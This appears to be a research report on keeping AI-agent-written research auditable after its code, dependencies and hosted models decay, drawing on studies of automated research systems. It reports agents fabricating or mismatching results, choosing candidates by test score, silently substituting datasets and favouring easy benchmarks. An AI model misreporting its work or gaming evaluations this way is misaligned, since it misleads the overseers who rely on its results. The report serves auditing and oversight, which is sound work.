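# Keeping AI-produced research verifiable after its code and software environment decay

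## What it means to check research later

A computational result is a number, table or chart that a program produced. Such results are often harder to verify than they should be. Anyone with the same program and inputs should be able to produce them again, but programs depend on other programs, inputs are stored on other people's servers, and both change. A script that ran in 2023 may therefore stop with an error in 2026, even if its author never changed it.

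AI agents have made this old problem more pressing. An agent here is a language model with tools that let it write files, run commands and search the web for hours without a person directing each step. In *How Far Are We From True Auto-Research?*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026) had three such agents produce 117 computer science papers, from the idea to the finished manuscript, for about nine dollars a paper. Two of the researchers then judged every paper against its code and output files. A laboratory can pay for a thousand times as many papers much more easily than it can find enough researchers to check them. Some checking will therefore happen months or years after the run, perhaps only when something has gone wrong and people want to know which earlier results still stand.

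### One experiment and what its number depends on

*PostTrainBench* (Rank, Bhatnagar and colleagues, 2026) gives agents a task small enough to follow from end to end. The agent gets a base model (a language model trained on raw text but not yet trained as an assistant), one Nvidia H100 graphics processor, internet access and ten hours. It must fine-tune the model, or train it further on chosen examples, so that the model scores as high as possible on a benchmark, a fixed set of test questions.

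In one run, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 worked to improve the score of Gemma-3-4B, a small open model from Google, on HumanEval, a set of short Python programming problems. After 104 turns over nine hours and twenty minutes, Gemma solved 37.3% of the problems, up from zero. The agent cost $4.62 to run. Agents have since improved at this kind of work. The best overall score in *PostTrainBench* was 23.2%, and *TrainExplorer* (2026) reports 32.9% for the newer Claude Opus 4.8.

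Suppose that the agent then writes a short paper whose main claim is the 37.3%. A good deal stands behind that one number.

| Ingredient | In this run | Where it came from |
|---|---|---|
| Training code | A script, train.py | The agent wrote it |
| Training data | Up to 30,000 programming exercises | The web |
| Starting weights | The numbers that make up Gemma-3-4B, and a configuration file that was missing at first | Hugging Face, an online store of models |
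| Libraries | Software for training the model and for running it | Many outside projects |
| Hardware | One H100 | The benchmark's organisers |
| Random seeds | The starting values for shuffling data and sampling answers | Absent from the published summary of the run |
| Scoring program | A script, evaluate.py, which the agent ran on 150 problems | The benchmark's organisers |
| Trained weights | The finished model | The run itself |

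The code, data, models, logs and instructions behind a result make up its artifact, which is separate from the paper that reports it. ETAPS, a group of European software conferences, uses the word for any digital object the authors created for the study or generated by conducting it, so it covers both a script and the model the script produces.

The software environment is the operating system, libraries, compilers and settings that train.py needs to run as it first did. Each library is a dependency, which is software by other people that the program needs. Libraries have their own dependencies, called transitive dependencies, which usually outnumber the ones the script names. If the agent asks for a library by name alone, the installer fetches the newest version. Pinning means naming the exact version.

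To move an environment to another machine, people commonly store it as a container image, a snapshot that the other machine can run. Docker, a widely used tool, builds the image from a recipe called a Dockerfile. *Docker Does Not Guarantee Reproducibility* (Malka, Zacchiroli and Zimmermann, 2026) gives an example whose five lines start from a minimal Python system, copy in a list of packages, install them, copy in the code, and set the command that starts it. The Dockerfile contains hardly any of the software itself, so Docker downloads most of it when building the image.

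An image rebuilt from the same recipe can match the original to different degrees. An image is rebuildable if the build still completes, even if the result differs from the original. Malka and colleagues call the result functionally equivalent if it contains the same versions of the same components, and bitwise reproducible if every bit of the new file matches the old one.

The agent also leaves a trace, a time-ordered record of what it read, wrote, ran and received in reply. Here it includes several details that a paper could easily omit. The first training run hit a time limit after almost six hours, when it was 38% complete. A smaller run led to a score of 28.7%, and the agent started the run that produced the 37.3% score with 48 minutes left. The starting score of zero came from 20 problems and the final score from 150.

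Opus 4.5 is a hosted model, which means users can reach it only through its owner's servers and cannot store a copy. An auditor can rerun train.py without the model, but needs it to check whether the agent would write the same script again. Scoring also depends on a hosted model for two of the seven benchmarks in *PostTrainBench*, creative writing and health advice, where OpenAI's GPT-5-mini grades the answers.

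Even a checker who has everything needed to rerun the experiment should not expect to get exactly 37.3%. In *A Sober Look at Progress in Language Model Reasoning* (2025), Hochlehnert, Bhatnagar and colleagues scored nine models on mathematics benchmarks with 20 random seeds each and found standard deviations of 5 to 15 percentage points. Moving one model between five computing clusters shifted its score by up to 8 points. The variation was largest on tests with only 30 or 40 questions, where a single answer moves the score by about three points, compared with two thirds of a point on a test with 150. *What We Observe as LLM Behavior Can Be a Side-effect* (2026) describes a benchmark score as a joint property of the model, prompt, scoring software and possibly the computing environment. With hosted models, a checker often cannot fix the seed, because most of the providers that *ReasonBENCH*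 (2025) covers offer no such setting.

### Four checks, from weakest to strongest

Reading the paper is the easiest way to check research, but also the weakest. Zhang and colleagues gave their 117 papers to an automated reviewer that saw only the manuscripts. Papers by Claude Code, one of the three agents, averaged 5.45 on a ten-point scale, about level with human submissions to ICLR, a leading machine-learning conference (5.42). Reviewers with access to the code and outputs scored the same papers 0.85 lower, but the two sets of reviewers also differed in other ways, so the size of that drop is hard to interpret. The manual inspection is firmer evidence, because a number in a paper either matches the results file or it doesn't. Results or settings in the paper disagreed with the artifact in 5% of the papers by OpenAI's Codex, 31% of those by Claude Code and 77% of those by Kimi Code. Newer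 agents may well do better, but a reader who has only the manuscript cannot tell which papers contain these mismatches.

The next step up is to inspect the code and logs without running anything. In the Gemma run, the agent tried to keep test problems out of its training data by dropping any example that defined a function with the same name as one in HumanEval. The published summary of the trace mentions a list of somewhat more than 70 names, but HumanEval has 164 problems. An auditor who reads train.py can question whether the filter covered the rest, which the score alone would give no reason to do.

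Hicsonmez, Samet and Marlet (2026), in *Position*, argue that conferences should require logs because they tie the reported numbers to real training and evaluation runs. They concede that logs do not rule out leaked test data or a manipulated dataset. They also propose a low-effort step towards re-execution, in which a reviewer runs only the scoring program on the model's saved answers. Five experienced reviewers needed about five minutes for a short script and 45 minutes to an hour for a long one. Rerunning the scoring catches mistakes in scoring and reporting, but an author could still have forged the answers.

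A case that predates AI agents shows how inspection can help years later. In 2017 a team reported a machine-learning method that identified suicidal young people from brain scans with 91% accuracy. According to Retraction Watch's *High-profile paper that used AI to identify suicide risk from brain scans* (2023), the psychologist Timothy Verstynen reread the paper in 2020 while looking for teaching material and began to suspect that information from the test cases had leaked into the model's development. The authors had by then released their code and some of their data. Verstynen and a colleague, Konrad Kording, spent a month working with these and developed the suspicion into a formal challenge, and the authors retracted the paper in 2023. Another critic, Simon Eickhoff, had published objections in 2021 that he considered fundamentally the same, but they had not led to a retraction. It is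 hard to know what would have happened if the code had disappeared before Verstynen and Kording could examine it.

Re-execution means running the original code on the original data to see whether it produces the reported result. Rougier, Hinsen and colleagues (2017) point out in *Sustainable computational science* that re-execution rules out many everyday mistakes, such as a mistyped parameter or a software version other than the one the authors thought they were using. It does not show that the code is right. If the agent's filter let test problems through, a second run of train.py will let them through again and give a result near 37.3%. A matching number can also conceal a substituted measurement, so *ReproBridge* (2026), a study of how to package machine-learning experiments for re-execution, adds a separate auditor for the evidence of each run.

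Reimplementation means writing new code from the paper's description to test the same claim. Rougier and colleagues consider it a much stronger indicator than re-execution, because two independent programs are unlikely to share a serious mistake. Desai, Abdelhamid and Padalkar (2024) rank it higher for similar reasons in *What is Reproducibility in Artificial Intelligence and Machine Learning Research?* It is also slow. Nicolas Rougier, a ReScience founder, once needed a published model of the brain, but its description was incomplete and partly wrong, and its 6,000 lines of code would not compile. Writing a 250-line replacement took three months.

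The original code is worth preserving even if the strongest check doesn't need it. Rougier and colleagues point out that a reimplementation can fail, and that it is then very difficult to find out why without the original. Suppose that new code written from the agent's paper brings Gemma to 25%. The paper may have left out a setting, the agent may have had a lucky seed, the new code may have a bug, or the agent may have invented the number. A reader would need the old code and trace to tell which of these happened.

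Artifacts seem to help before that point too. *The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Open Science in AI* (2024) reports successful reproduction attempts for six of the seven studies that shared code and data, against 33% of those that shared only data. The sample was 22 papers, and researchers who share code may be more careful in general, so the gap is suggestive at best.

This report uses "re-execution" and "reimplementation" because the literature uses "reproduced" and "replicated" inconsistently. ACM, the main professional society for computing, awards badges to papers whose results others have confirmed. "Results Reproduced" now means that an independent group got the result using the authors' artifacts, and "Results Replicated" means that the group used its own. ACM swapped the two meanings in 2020 (*New Changes to Badging Terminology*), so readers need a badge's date to know which meaning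 applies.

### Another machine, or another year

*Reproducibility of Build Environments through Space and Time* (Malka, Zacchiroli and Zimmermann, 2024) distinguishes reproducibility in space from reproducibility in time. An environment is reproducible in space if somebody can obtain exactly the same components on another machine, and reproducible in time if somebody can still do so years later.

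In artifact evaluation, a conference reviews whether a paper's artifact is available, works and reproduces the main results. This review mostly tests the first property. At SPLASH, a programming conference, authors may submit the artifact once the paper has been accepted or given a minor revision. Success on a reviewer's laptop that month is weak evidence that the same files will work five years later.

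An artifact can stop working even if nobody changes it, because much of what it depends on is stored elsewhere. Suppose the agent stored train.py with a Dockerfile and a list of unpinned packages. Two years later, the same build fetches newer packages, which may no longer work together or may work but give a different score. Pinning the versions prevents that, but the build still has to download them, and it fails if the package server has removed a file. The base image that the Dockerfile starts from can also disappear. In their Docker study, Malka and colleagues quote a paper reporting that Docker's public registry has purged images that no one had downloaded for a long time. More than half of the 2023 images that they tried to retrieve themselves were gone.

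A more unusual cause of failure is an expired security certificate, a file that a computer uses to verify the identity of another computer. When Malka and colleagues rebuilt a large collection of packages from 2017, there were very few failures, but one package failed its tests because a certificate had expired.

The agent's training data came from a web address, which can fail in two ways. In link rot, the address no longer leads to anything. In content drift, the address still works, but the content has changed since the agent used it. Content drift is worse because the download succeeds and no error appears. Hosted models add another dependency, because nobody can download a copy to keep. Once its owner withdraws GPT-5-mini, nobody can reproduce the scores it assigned.

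Reading requires only that the paper survives. Inspection requires code, logs and a trace that somebody can still find and open. Re-execution requires nearly everything listed in the table to work at the same time, while reimplementation requires a good description and any data and weights the new code must share with the old. The question is which of these checks people lose when artifacts decay, and whether oversight of AI-produced research fails as a result. This matters most for automated alignment researchers (AARs), AI agents that propose, run and report experiments on making AI systems behave as intended, because developers may rely on their results when deciding how far to trust the next system. The answer depends on how fast artifacts decay, which researchers have measured for several kinds, and on how often a late check would have changed a conclusion, which is much harder to measure.

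## Deciding what a later auditor must be able to check

A full record of the Gemma run would include every version of train.py, the 30,000 programming exercises, the trained weights and the output of every command. Few teams will keep that much for every run, and a team that keeps whatever is convenient may throw away a file an auditor needs. It is safer to list the errors that could have produced the reported 37.3% without showing in the paper, then keep the files that would reveal them. If the agent trained Gemma on test problems, an auditor needs the training data to find out. If the agent tried twenty settings and reported only the luckiest result, the auditor needs the other nineteen.

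### Errors that the manuscript hides

Luo, Kasirzadeh and Shah (2026), in *The more you automate, the less you see*, looked for four kinds of error in two open-source systems that carry out machine-learning research from start to finish. One, Agent Laboratory, is designed to help scientists carry out their own ideas, with as much or as little human feedback as they like. The other, The AI Scientist v2, works without human feedback and explores many versions of an experiment as branches of a tree. Papers from such systems can look respectable. Lu, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Towards end-to-end automation of AI research*, report that a manuscript by The AI Scientist passed the first round of peer review for a workshop at a leading machine-learning conference.

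Luo and colleagues invented a task that could not have been in either system's training data. Each example is a row of coloured shapes, and a hidden rule accepts or rejects it. One rule might require exactly three triangles and a red shape in fourth place. Because the researchers controlled the rules, the difficulty and the errors in the data, they knew what results an honestly run experiment could produce.

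In a test of benchmark selection, each system had to pick four of 20 versions of the task, listed under random names and in random order. The list could include the best score so far on each version, which was higher for the easier ones. Over 1,000 runs, more than 80% of Agent Laboratory's selections were the first four on the list. The AI Scientist v2 chose evenly across difficulty levels when it could not see the earlier scores, and favoured easy versions when it could. A reader of the finished paper sees only the four chosen benchmarks, and needs the original list to know what the system passed over.

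Data leakage means that information from the test set reaches the model during training. The researchers flipped 20% or 30% of the labels at random, so a model trained without leakage could score at most about 80% or 70%. Neither system consistently exceeded that limit in a way that would indicate leakage. Some scores did exceed it because the system had tested its method on a reduced dataset or one it had made up. Both systems often did this without saying so in the paper. An auditor can find the substitution in the code that loads the data.

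The test for metric misuse used two equally valid accuracy scores, one giving more weight to examples with varied shapes and the other to examples with varied colours. Luo and colleagues planted errors in the test labels to make the two scores diverge. They found no clear sign that either system picked the higher score. Agent Laboratory reported only the shape score whenever the instructions listed it first, even if the colour score was higher. The AI Scientist v2 often ignored both scores and reported something it had not been asked for. An auditor needs the instructions each system received to notice either behaviour.

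The clearest failure was post-hoc selection, which means running several experiments and reporting the one that did best on the test. Each system had to choose among five candidate results. Researchers normally make such choices using validation data and leave the test data for the end. Luo and colleagues reversed the test scores, so that the candidate with the best training and validation results had the worst test score. Agent Laboratory picked that candidate 78.5% of the time before the reversal and 43.5% after it. The AI Scientist v2 picked the candidate with the worst training and validation results in nearly half of the trials. The bias is part of both systems' design, because they feed test scores into the function that ranks candidates.

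Only a record of discarded attempts can reveal selective reporting. Discarded work is common even in honest research. *Why LLMs Aren't Scientists Yet* describes a team whose agents attempted four research ideas, of which three failed and one became a published paper. The team reported its failures, but if it hadn't, a reader of the published paper could not have known how many attempts were behind it.

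Luo and colleagues then tested whether an automated auditor, a language model with written rules for each error, could find these problems in finished projects. They built a set with equal numbers of flawed and clean projects for each error. The flawed examples of benchmark selection and post-hoc selection had occurred naturally. Leakage and metric misuse had been rare or absent, so they planted these errors in normal projects. They also added a fifth category, dataset fabrication, to cover the undisclosed datasets from the leakage test. Its flawed examples were both natural and planted.

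With the paper alone, the auditor classified 53.7% of cases correctly, when guessing would get 50%. With the logs and code as well, it got 81.5% right. Its F1 score, which combines the share of flawed projects it caught with the share of its flags that were correct, rose from 0.42 to 0.81. These figures imply that the auditor caught about a third of the flawed projects from the paper alone. With the full record, it caught nearly four fifths but also wrongly flagged about one clean project in six. At those rates, if only ten papers in a hundred had a flaw, rather than half, as in the test set, the auditor would raise about 22 flags, and about 14 of them would be false alarms.

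The auditor's rules also described the error it should look for, an advantage that a later auditor may lack. Because the auditor in the experiment received the logs and code together, the results do not show which of the two a team should keep if it cannot keep both.

### What reading the files exposes

*FABSCORE* (Chen, Zhao and colleagues) comes closer to separating the two because it checks papers one claim at a time, where a claim is a single reported number or a figure. A coding agent lists a paper's claims and compares each with the code, data and stored logs. If that doesn't settle a claim, the agent runs the experiment. It then gives the claim one of six verdicts: verified, unverifiable because there is no relevant code, unverifiable because there is too little evidence, data fabrication, experiment fabrication, or result fabrication. The three fabrication verdicts refer to mismatches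 in the input data, the procedure and the reported value, respectively. If a claim has several of these faults, the earliest in that order decides the verdict. "Fabrication" here covers any mismatch, including one caused by a bug, so it does not imply intent to deceive.

Chen and colleagues applied this to 6,978 claims in 144 AI-generated papers. They verified 50.0% of the claims, labelled 21.2% as fabricated and could not verify the remaining 28.8%. The papers came from three automated systems and from Agents4Science, a 2025 conference whose submissions had AI systems as their main authors.

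| Source of the papers | Papers | Share with at least one fabrication |
|---|---|---|
| FARS | 30 | 10.0% |
| AI Scientist | 30 | 43.3% |
| MLR-Agent | 30 | 50.0% |
| Agents4Science, accepted | 27 | 59.3% |
| Agents4Science, rejected | 27 | 81.5% |

Papers had 48 claims on average, and the last column counts every paper with at least one bad claim. The share of claims that were bad ranges from 0.4% for FARS, the newest system, to 53.6% for MLR-Agent, so the overall 21.2% is a poor guide to any particular system. Current agents may do better than most of these.

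The flags are reliable. Human experts examined those in 30 papers and confirmed 142 of 144. It is less clear how many fabrications the method misses, since nobody searched the papers for the rest, but one comparison suggests it misses many. Chen and colleagues used Claude Code as the checking agent because it raised few false alarms. When they tried OpenAI's Codex on the same 30 papers, it raised 337 flags, and the experts confirmed 270. The two agents may have divided the papers into claims differently, but the true rate is probably above 21.2%.

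About four fifths of the fabrications were in the experiment, where the code didn't do what the paper described. One Agents4Science paper reported a success rate of 85.5%, defined as the share of trials that reached a goal, but the code set the rate to 0.85 and added random noise. Anyone can see this by reading the script, without running it.

In 85.9% of the 206 result fabrications, the paper contradicted logs or other saved files, and in 10.2% it contradicted a fresh run. One FARS paper, for example, claimed a difference of about 10 percentage points, but its own results file showed 2.2. These figures may understate the value of re-execution, because the agent ran only the claims that reading had left open and could not finish long experiments. Still, code and logs are usually small compared with datasets and weights, and they exposed most of what Chen and colleagues found.

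All 144 papers came with code, but more than a quarter of the claims remained unverifiable. Agents4Science's *Code Audit Report* on one submission shows how that can happen. The paper gave detection rates, but the submission contained no script that calculated them. All the results were on an outside website, with no copies in the submission and no version history to show when the experiments had run. If that site closes, an auditor will not be able to determine from the remaining code what the authors measured.

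### Errors that agree with their own records

A reported number can match the log and still be wrong if the same mistake went into both. Dong (2026), in *What Moves the Ceiling on Automated Audit*, measured this problem in a study with hypotheses and stopping rules fixed in advance. Dong packaged each of 74 correct programs for scientific calculations with a log, a results file and a short report in which every number pointed to the line it came from. Dong then made a faulty copy of each package. In 49 copies, the files contradicted one another. In the other 25, the log, results file and report all contained the same wrong value, which was off by either 5% or a factor of a thousand.

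A simple program that compared each number with its source caught all 49 contradictions and none of the 25 consistent errors. A language model from a different company than the one behind the code caught 23 of the 25, usually by working out the answer from the code. In one case, the report gave 1,000 for a quantity that the model calculated as 1. Two of the 23 catches relied on incorrect arithmetic. The model also flagged 12 of the 74 clean packages, but 8 of them for real defects that Dong had introduced by accident. Re-execution missed four faults because the correct values were close to zero and the comparison tolerated small differences.

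Logs and results files are therefore enough to check the reporting, but checking the result itself also requires the code and its inputs. In Dong's study, the calculations were small enough for a model to do by hand, but nobody could read train.py and work out that Gemma should score 37.3%. For an experiment of that size, the auditor has to rerun something, even if it is only the scoring program on the model's saved answers.

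An auditor needs a description of the data as well as the file. Dong also planted faults in 140 tables of physical measurements, each with a note on the meaning and unit of every column. A program based on those notes caught 92 of the tables, the model caught 65, and together they caught 112. In one table, Dong had converted an average atomic radius to another unit. The model flagged the resulting 1.6 picometres as impossible for three atoms whose radii spanned 135 picometres. Without a note of the units, an auditor would have had much less reason to object. The model found none of the tables with duplicated rows or a shuffled target column, faults that a program can find by comparing many rows. The faults were artificial and the tables were small, so the catch rates may not carry over to real projects.

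### What the makers of research systems release

Luo and colleagues had full records because they ran the systems themselves, and Chen and colleagues chose only papers that came with code, but an outside auditor often gets less. *Autonomous Research Agents* (Ding, Nannapaneni and colleagues, 2026) counted what the makers of such systems release. The team searched several databases for work from 2023 to June 2026, added a few older or neighbouring systems for contrast, and had 125 records after removing duplicates. Thirty-five met their definition of an autonomous research agent, and they recorded the details of 26 from the full text. One of the 26 was a study and another was a position paper, which left 24 runnable systems.

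Twenty of the 24 systems (83%) released their code, 17 (71%) released their prompts, and 16 (67%) disclosed how they chose which results to report. Only nine (38%) released random seeds or execution traces. At least one of the nine, ResearchAgent, released seeds without traces, so at most eight (33%) released the traces that would expose post-hoc selection.

Each of the 24 systems accounts for about four percentage points. One person did the coding. A second coder, working from the abstracts of ten systems, agreed with 90% of the judgements about released artifacts but only 60% of those about result selection, so the 67% is the less reliable figure. Ding and colleagues did not try to run the code, and some of the 20 repositories may already fail.

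### Whether one audit at release is enough

Auditing is easiest on the day of release, when the software still installs, the hosted models are still available, and the authors remember what they did. Luo and colleagues recommend that authors check the full workflow before they submit and that journals and conferences ask for the logs and code. They also list storage cost as a practical constraint, so someone who has paid for a thorough audit might reasonably want to keep only the verdict.

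Dong describes a system that makes such a verdict more trustworthy. When a project passes, the system issues a receipt that identifies the exact versions of the files and the auditor's rules and includes a digital fingerprint of the findings. People who distrust the operator can recompute the fingerprint to see whether anyone has altered the findings, but only if they have the recorded evidence. A valid receipt proves only that the audit took place, and the auditor may still have missed something.

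Auditors miss a lot. Dong gave a model short Python functions that had passed their visible tests but failed hidden ones. One reading caught 10.7% of the faulty functions, and eight readings caught 30.0%. Twenty readings by three families of models caught 48.2% but also flagged 36.0% of the correct functions. These faults were unusually hard to find because the visible tests had already removed the easy ones. Still, a project that passes an audit in 2026 could fail a better one in 2028, if its files survive. The later auditor may also know of new kinds of error. Luo and colleagues set out to study four kinds and found a fifth, dataset fabrication, only when they examined the results.

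Some errors in research are found only after publication. In December 2023, two papers in *Nature* reported that AI had found more than 2.2 million new materials and that a robotic laboratory had made 41. According to AI as Normal Technology's *Scientists should use AI as a tool, not an oracle*, critics soon concluded that the team had misidentified most of the 41 and that the rest were already known. Other critics examined 250 compounds from the larger dataset and judged them mostly junk, a check that required access to the data. The brain-scan study of suicide risk was retracted after six years. Princeton University's *Leakage and the Reproducibility Crisis in ML-based Science* lists many more failures in studies that use machine-learning performance as scientific evidence. These known failures don't show how often late checks find errors, because they leave out the papers that nobody re-examined.

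Errors also spread to later work. Princeton University, describing a reporting checklist for machine-learning research, warns that new work cannot reliably build on old results unless people can validate them. Suppose a second agent trains another model on the exercises from the Gemma run. If the first agent's filter missed some test problems, both models' scores are too high. An auditor of the second paper would have to check the first project's data to find the cause, possibly long after that project passed its own audit.

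The number of papers makes a careful audit at release less likely. *Winning Reviews, Losing Discovery?* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) cites the 19,525 valid submissions to ICLR 2026 to motivate a mathematical model of peer review. In the model, authors choose between exploratory research and work designed for acceptance, while reviewers choose between careful and superficial checking. Papers that are easier to produce add to reviewers' workload and make superficial checking more attractive, which in turn rewards more such papers. With the paper's illustrative parameters, the scientific value of accepted work falls by 40% while the number of accepted papers stays the same. Careful outside audits guarantee a recovery only if they cover more than three quarters of submissions. The model shows how this cycle could work, but does not measure whether it is happening.

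Automated auditors could read every submission, but someone has to deal with the problems they flag. At the false-alarm rate implied by Luo and colleagues' figures, 19,525 sound papers would produce about 3,000 mistaken flags. Liu and colleagues suggest moving some of the effort to after publication, with rewards for anyone who reproduces a claim, finds a decisive counterexample or documents a correction. People would then check the claims that turn out to matter, which they could do only if the artifacts were still available.

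Whether one audit is enough depends on the claim. An auditor can fully check on the day of release whether a paper copied its numbers correctly from a results file, and a later auditor would only get the same answer. An early audit is also the best chance to rerun anything that relies on a hosted model. Claims that something did not happen are harder to settle. A claim that no test data leaked is only as reliable as the search for leaks, and a later auditor may search better or look somewhere new. Results that other people build on should also stay open to later audits, because each new use increases the harm a mistake can do. For a score that nobody will reuse, a single audit is probably enough.

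The minimum evidence listed below is based on what the auditors in these studies needed to find each kind of error. Nobody has yet tested such a list as a whole.

| Claim | Minimum evidence to keep | Is one audit at release enough? |
|---|---|---|
| The paper reports the measured numbers correctly | Results files and scoring logs, with a pointer from each number to its source | Usually |
| The experiment followed the method in the paper | All the code that ran, including the scoring code, and its settings | No, because a single reading misses many faults |
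| The result itself is correct | Code, inputs and a working environment; for a cheaper partial check, the model's saved answers and the scoring program | Only if nobody builds on the result |
| No test data reached the training data | Both datasets, and the code that loaded and filtered them | No |
| The result is not the best of many attempts | Results of every run in time order, including abandoned ones, and the rule for choosing among them | No |
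| The benchmarks and metrics suit the question | The original instructions, the options on offer and every score the system calculated | Often, if the auditor knows the field |
| The data measures what the paper describes | The data, its origin, and the meaning and unit of each column | No, because new checks can find new faults |
| A hosted model gave these scores | Exact prompts, raw answers, the model's name and version, and the date | For the rerun, it may be the only chance; auditors can reread the answers later |

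## Recording the run while it happens

Some of that evidence exists only while the agent is working. A year after the Gemma run, an auditor can probably still download Gemma-3-4B, but can't find out which seed shuffled the training data or what the first version of train.py looked like unless a program saved that information during the run. By the time someone fills in a checklist at the end of the project, it may already be lost.

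### What is gone when the run ends

| What to save | In the Gemma run | Why it is hard to recover |
|---|---|---|
| Exact code | Every version of train.py that ran | The agent overwrites the file |
| Installed dependencies | Name and version of every package on the machine | The same install command fetches newer versions later |
| Random seeds | Those for shuffling data and sampling answers | A program may pick them at random and never print them |
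| Prompts | The task and the agent software's standing instructions | The software's maker may change them in the next release |
| Model identifiers | The exact version of Opus 4.5 and the settings it ran with | A general model name can later point to a newer version |
| Tool outputs | Web pages, command output and error messages | Pages change, and a command may print something else next time |
| Failed and discarded runs | The run that timed out at 38%, and the one that scored 28.7% | The agent may delete or overwrite them |
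| The scorer's replies | Pass or fail for each of the 150 problems | If a hosted model does the grading, its owner may withdraw it |

The record should include the model's replies along with the tool outputs, because the model may reply differently if asked again. *Causal Agent Replay* (2026) explains that hosted models vary even at temperature 0, the setting that should make a model always choose its most likely next word. They vary because rounding errors depend on the order of the arithmetic, which changes with the number of requests the server handles together. A model running alone on a local machine with a fixed seed repeated its output exactly. *Replayable Financial Agents* (2026) recommends saving both the settings the researcher requested and those the software actually sent, and treats a seed as useful information rather than a guarantee of identical output.

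An auditor can work without an exact repeat of the run. According to *LLM Non-Determinism in Deterministic Processes* (2026), explaining why a team accepted a result requires a linked record of the inputs, tool interactions, checks and outcome. Saving this record takes little time. In *Chronicle*, Chawla and Koul (2026) measured 23 microseconds for each recorded exchange, or 0.008% of a model call assumed to last 300 milliseconds. Their test used six recorded failures and simulated models, so it gives little indication of how much storage a nine-hour training run would need.

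Records of discarded runs can show where a wrong number came from. In *ScientistOne*, Meng, Dalvi Mishra and colleagues (2026) audited 75 papers by five automated research systems. One paper by The AI Scientist v2 reported a score of 25.39, but the program submitted with it scored 22.79. The auditors found the 25.39 in a saved summary of side experiments, where it belonged to a different version of the program. Three more of the system's papers had taken a score from the wrong experiment, and one of those scores was worse than the correct one. Without the side experiments, the auditors could not have told a mix-up from an invented number.

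Researchers can sometimes rebuild missing pieces afterwards. In *Trace2Eval*, Shi, Jie and colleagues (2026) reconstructed the starting files and software environments of real coding sessions from incomplete traces. Their agents restored the files that the trace showed, inferred the rest or took it from public sources, then replayed the session and repaired whatever went wrong. The team accepted 82.6% of the reconstructed workspaces. The average replay score was 0.9175, where 1 means that every tool call gave the recorded result. The reconstructions are good enough for their purpose, which was to test new agents on realistic tasks, but they are weaker as evidence of the original session because a file that a model wrote to make the replay work may differ from the one the user had.

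### The packages that nobody lists

Of the items in the table, dependencies are the easiest to think you have saved when you haven't. In *AI-Generated Code Is Not Reproducible (Yet)*, Vangala, Adibifar and colleagues (2025) gave the same 100 programming tasks (40 in Python, 35 in JavaScript and 25 in Java) to Claude Code, OpenAI's Codex and Google's Gemini. Every prompt asked for a complete list of dependencies with versions and ended with an instruction to make the project "100% reproducible". Before running each of the 300 projects, the team reset the server to the same 91 packages and installed only what the agent had listed. They counted any project that needed a fix as a failure.

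As delivered, 205 projects (68.3%) ran. The rate was 89.2% for Python, 61.9% for JavaScript and 44.0% for Java. Missing packages caused only 10 of the 95 failures. Bugs such as wrong file paths caused another 50, and 16 projects were too malformed to process. The 68.3% therefore mostly measures how well agents from 2025 wrote code, and newer agents may do much better.

The second finding, that a program can load many more packages than the agent lists, matters more for preservation. Vangala and colleagues distinguish three layers of dependencies. Claimed dependencies are the packages that the agent lists. Working dependencies are those plus any that a person has to add before the code runs. Runtime dependencies are everything that the program loads, including transitive dependencies. In one machine-learning project, the agent claimed three packages (scikit-learn, pandas and matplotlib). The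 code also imported a fourth, numpy, and loaded 52 packages in total when it ran.

Projects in the study had on average 13.5 times as many runtime dependencies as claimed ones, but this figure is uncertain because the paper gives two conflicting sets of ratios. The figure matches the plain average of the first set, which is 12.3 for Python, 9.7 for JavaScript and 18.4 for Java. A chart in the same paper shows ratios of 2.5, 1.0 and 9.5, which average about 4.3. The team suggests that the 1.0 may mean their JavaScript tool detected only direct dependencies, but the paper does not reconcile the two sets. In both sets, runtime dependencies clearly outnumber claimed ones in Python and Java.

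On the day of the run, the gap does no harm because the installer finds the other 49 packages. It chooses versions that are current that day, but nobody records them. Even if the agent pinned its three packages, an installer two years later could combine those exact versions with newer versions of the other 49. Suppose each package independently has a 1% chance per year of a release that breaks the project. The chance of at least one break within a year is then 3% for three packages and 41% for 52. Real packages break at different rates and often together, so the 41% is only an illustration, but it shows why pinning only a few packages is less safe than it seems.

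Vangala and colleagues recommend publishing a lock file, which lists every installed package with its exact version. In Python, one command prints such a list in about a second. The command has to run on the machine that produced the result, before anyone updates or deletes that machine.

Whether the software environment gets recorded seems to depend more on the software around the model than on the model itself. In *K-Dense BYOK*, Brueckner, Patel and colleagues (2026) gave 20 research prompts to their company's research assistant and to two competing products. Their assistant and Anthropic's Claude Science both used Claude Opus 4.8. All 20 output folders from their assistant contained a record of the software environment, but none of the 20 from Claude Science did. The company ran and scored the comparison itself, but the presence of a file is hard to misjudge. According to Anthropic's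 documentation, Claude Science keeps such a record inside the application, so the export may have left it out. It is therefore worth checking that the exported folder contains the record before archiving a project.

### Replaying a trace

A good trace lets somebody else repeat what the agent did, starting from a commit, which is a snapshot of the project's files saved by the version-control tool Git. A trace is re-executable if it meets two criteria. The edit criterion is that repeating every recorded file edit, starting from the commit before the session, produces exactly the files that the agent committed. The command criterion is that every command, run again in the same folder, prints the same output byte for byte.

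Most traces can meet the edit criterion, because an edit is only text to insert or replace. *How Much Do Coding Agents Over-Edit, and Why?* (2026) replayed the edits from agents' attempts at SWE-bench Verified, a set of real bugs in open-source software. In 96.7% of the traces, the result matched the agent's submitted changes exactly. An agent can also change a file by running a script that rewrites it, and replaying only the edits will miss that change.

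Commands are harder to repeat. To restart agents from the middle of failed runs on the same benchmark, Shen, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *Executable Prefix Values for Locating Agent Failures*, had to recreate the machine's state at each step. They started a fresh container, reran the recorded commands in order, and compared the output and changed files with the originals, after masking values that nobody expects to repeat, such as times, temporary folder names and memory addresses. Only 70 of 94 traces (74%) replayed. The others had printed values that really do differ between runs.

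These conditions were easy because the original container images were still available and the agents had no network access. More traces would have failed without the masking, which the command criterion does not allow. Most of the important commands in the Gemma run would also fail, because training scripts usually print elapsed times, the web pages may have changed, and a run that timed out at 38% might reach 37% or 39% on another attempt.

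A failed replay shows that the output depended on something outside the trace, such as the clock, the network, a package version or a seed. The trace itself may still be accurate. The best time to attempt a replay is straight after the run, when somebody can still add the missing item to the record.

Traces can also lose information before anyone saves them. *Dissecting model behavior through agent trajectories* (Gupta, Chaturvedi and colleagues, 2026) describes agent software that cuts the middle out of long command outputs before passing them to the model. A recorder should keep the full output to show what happened, and the shortened one to help explain what the agent did next.

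### Linking each claim to its evidence

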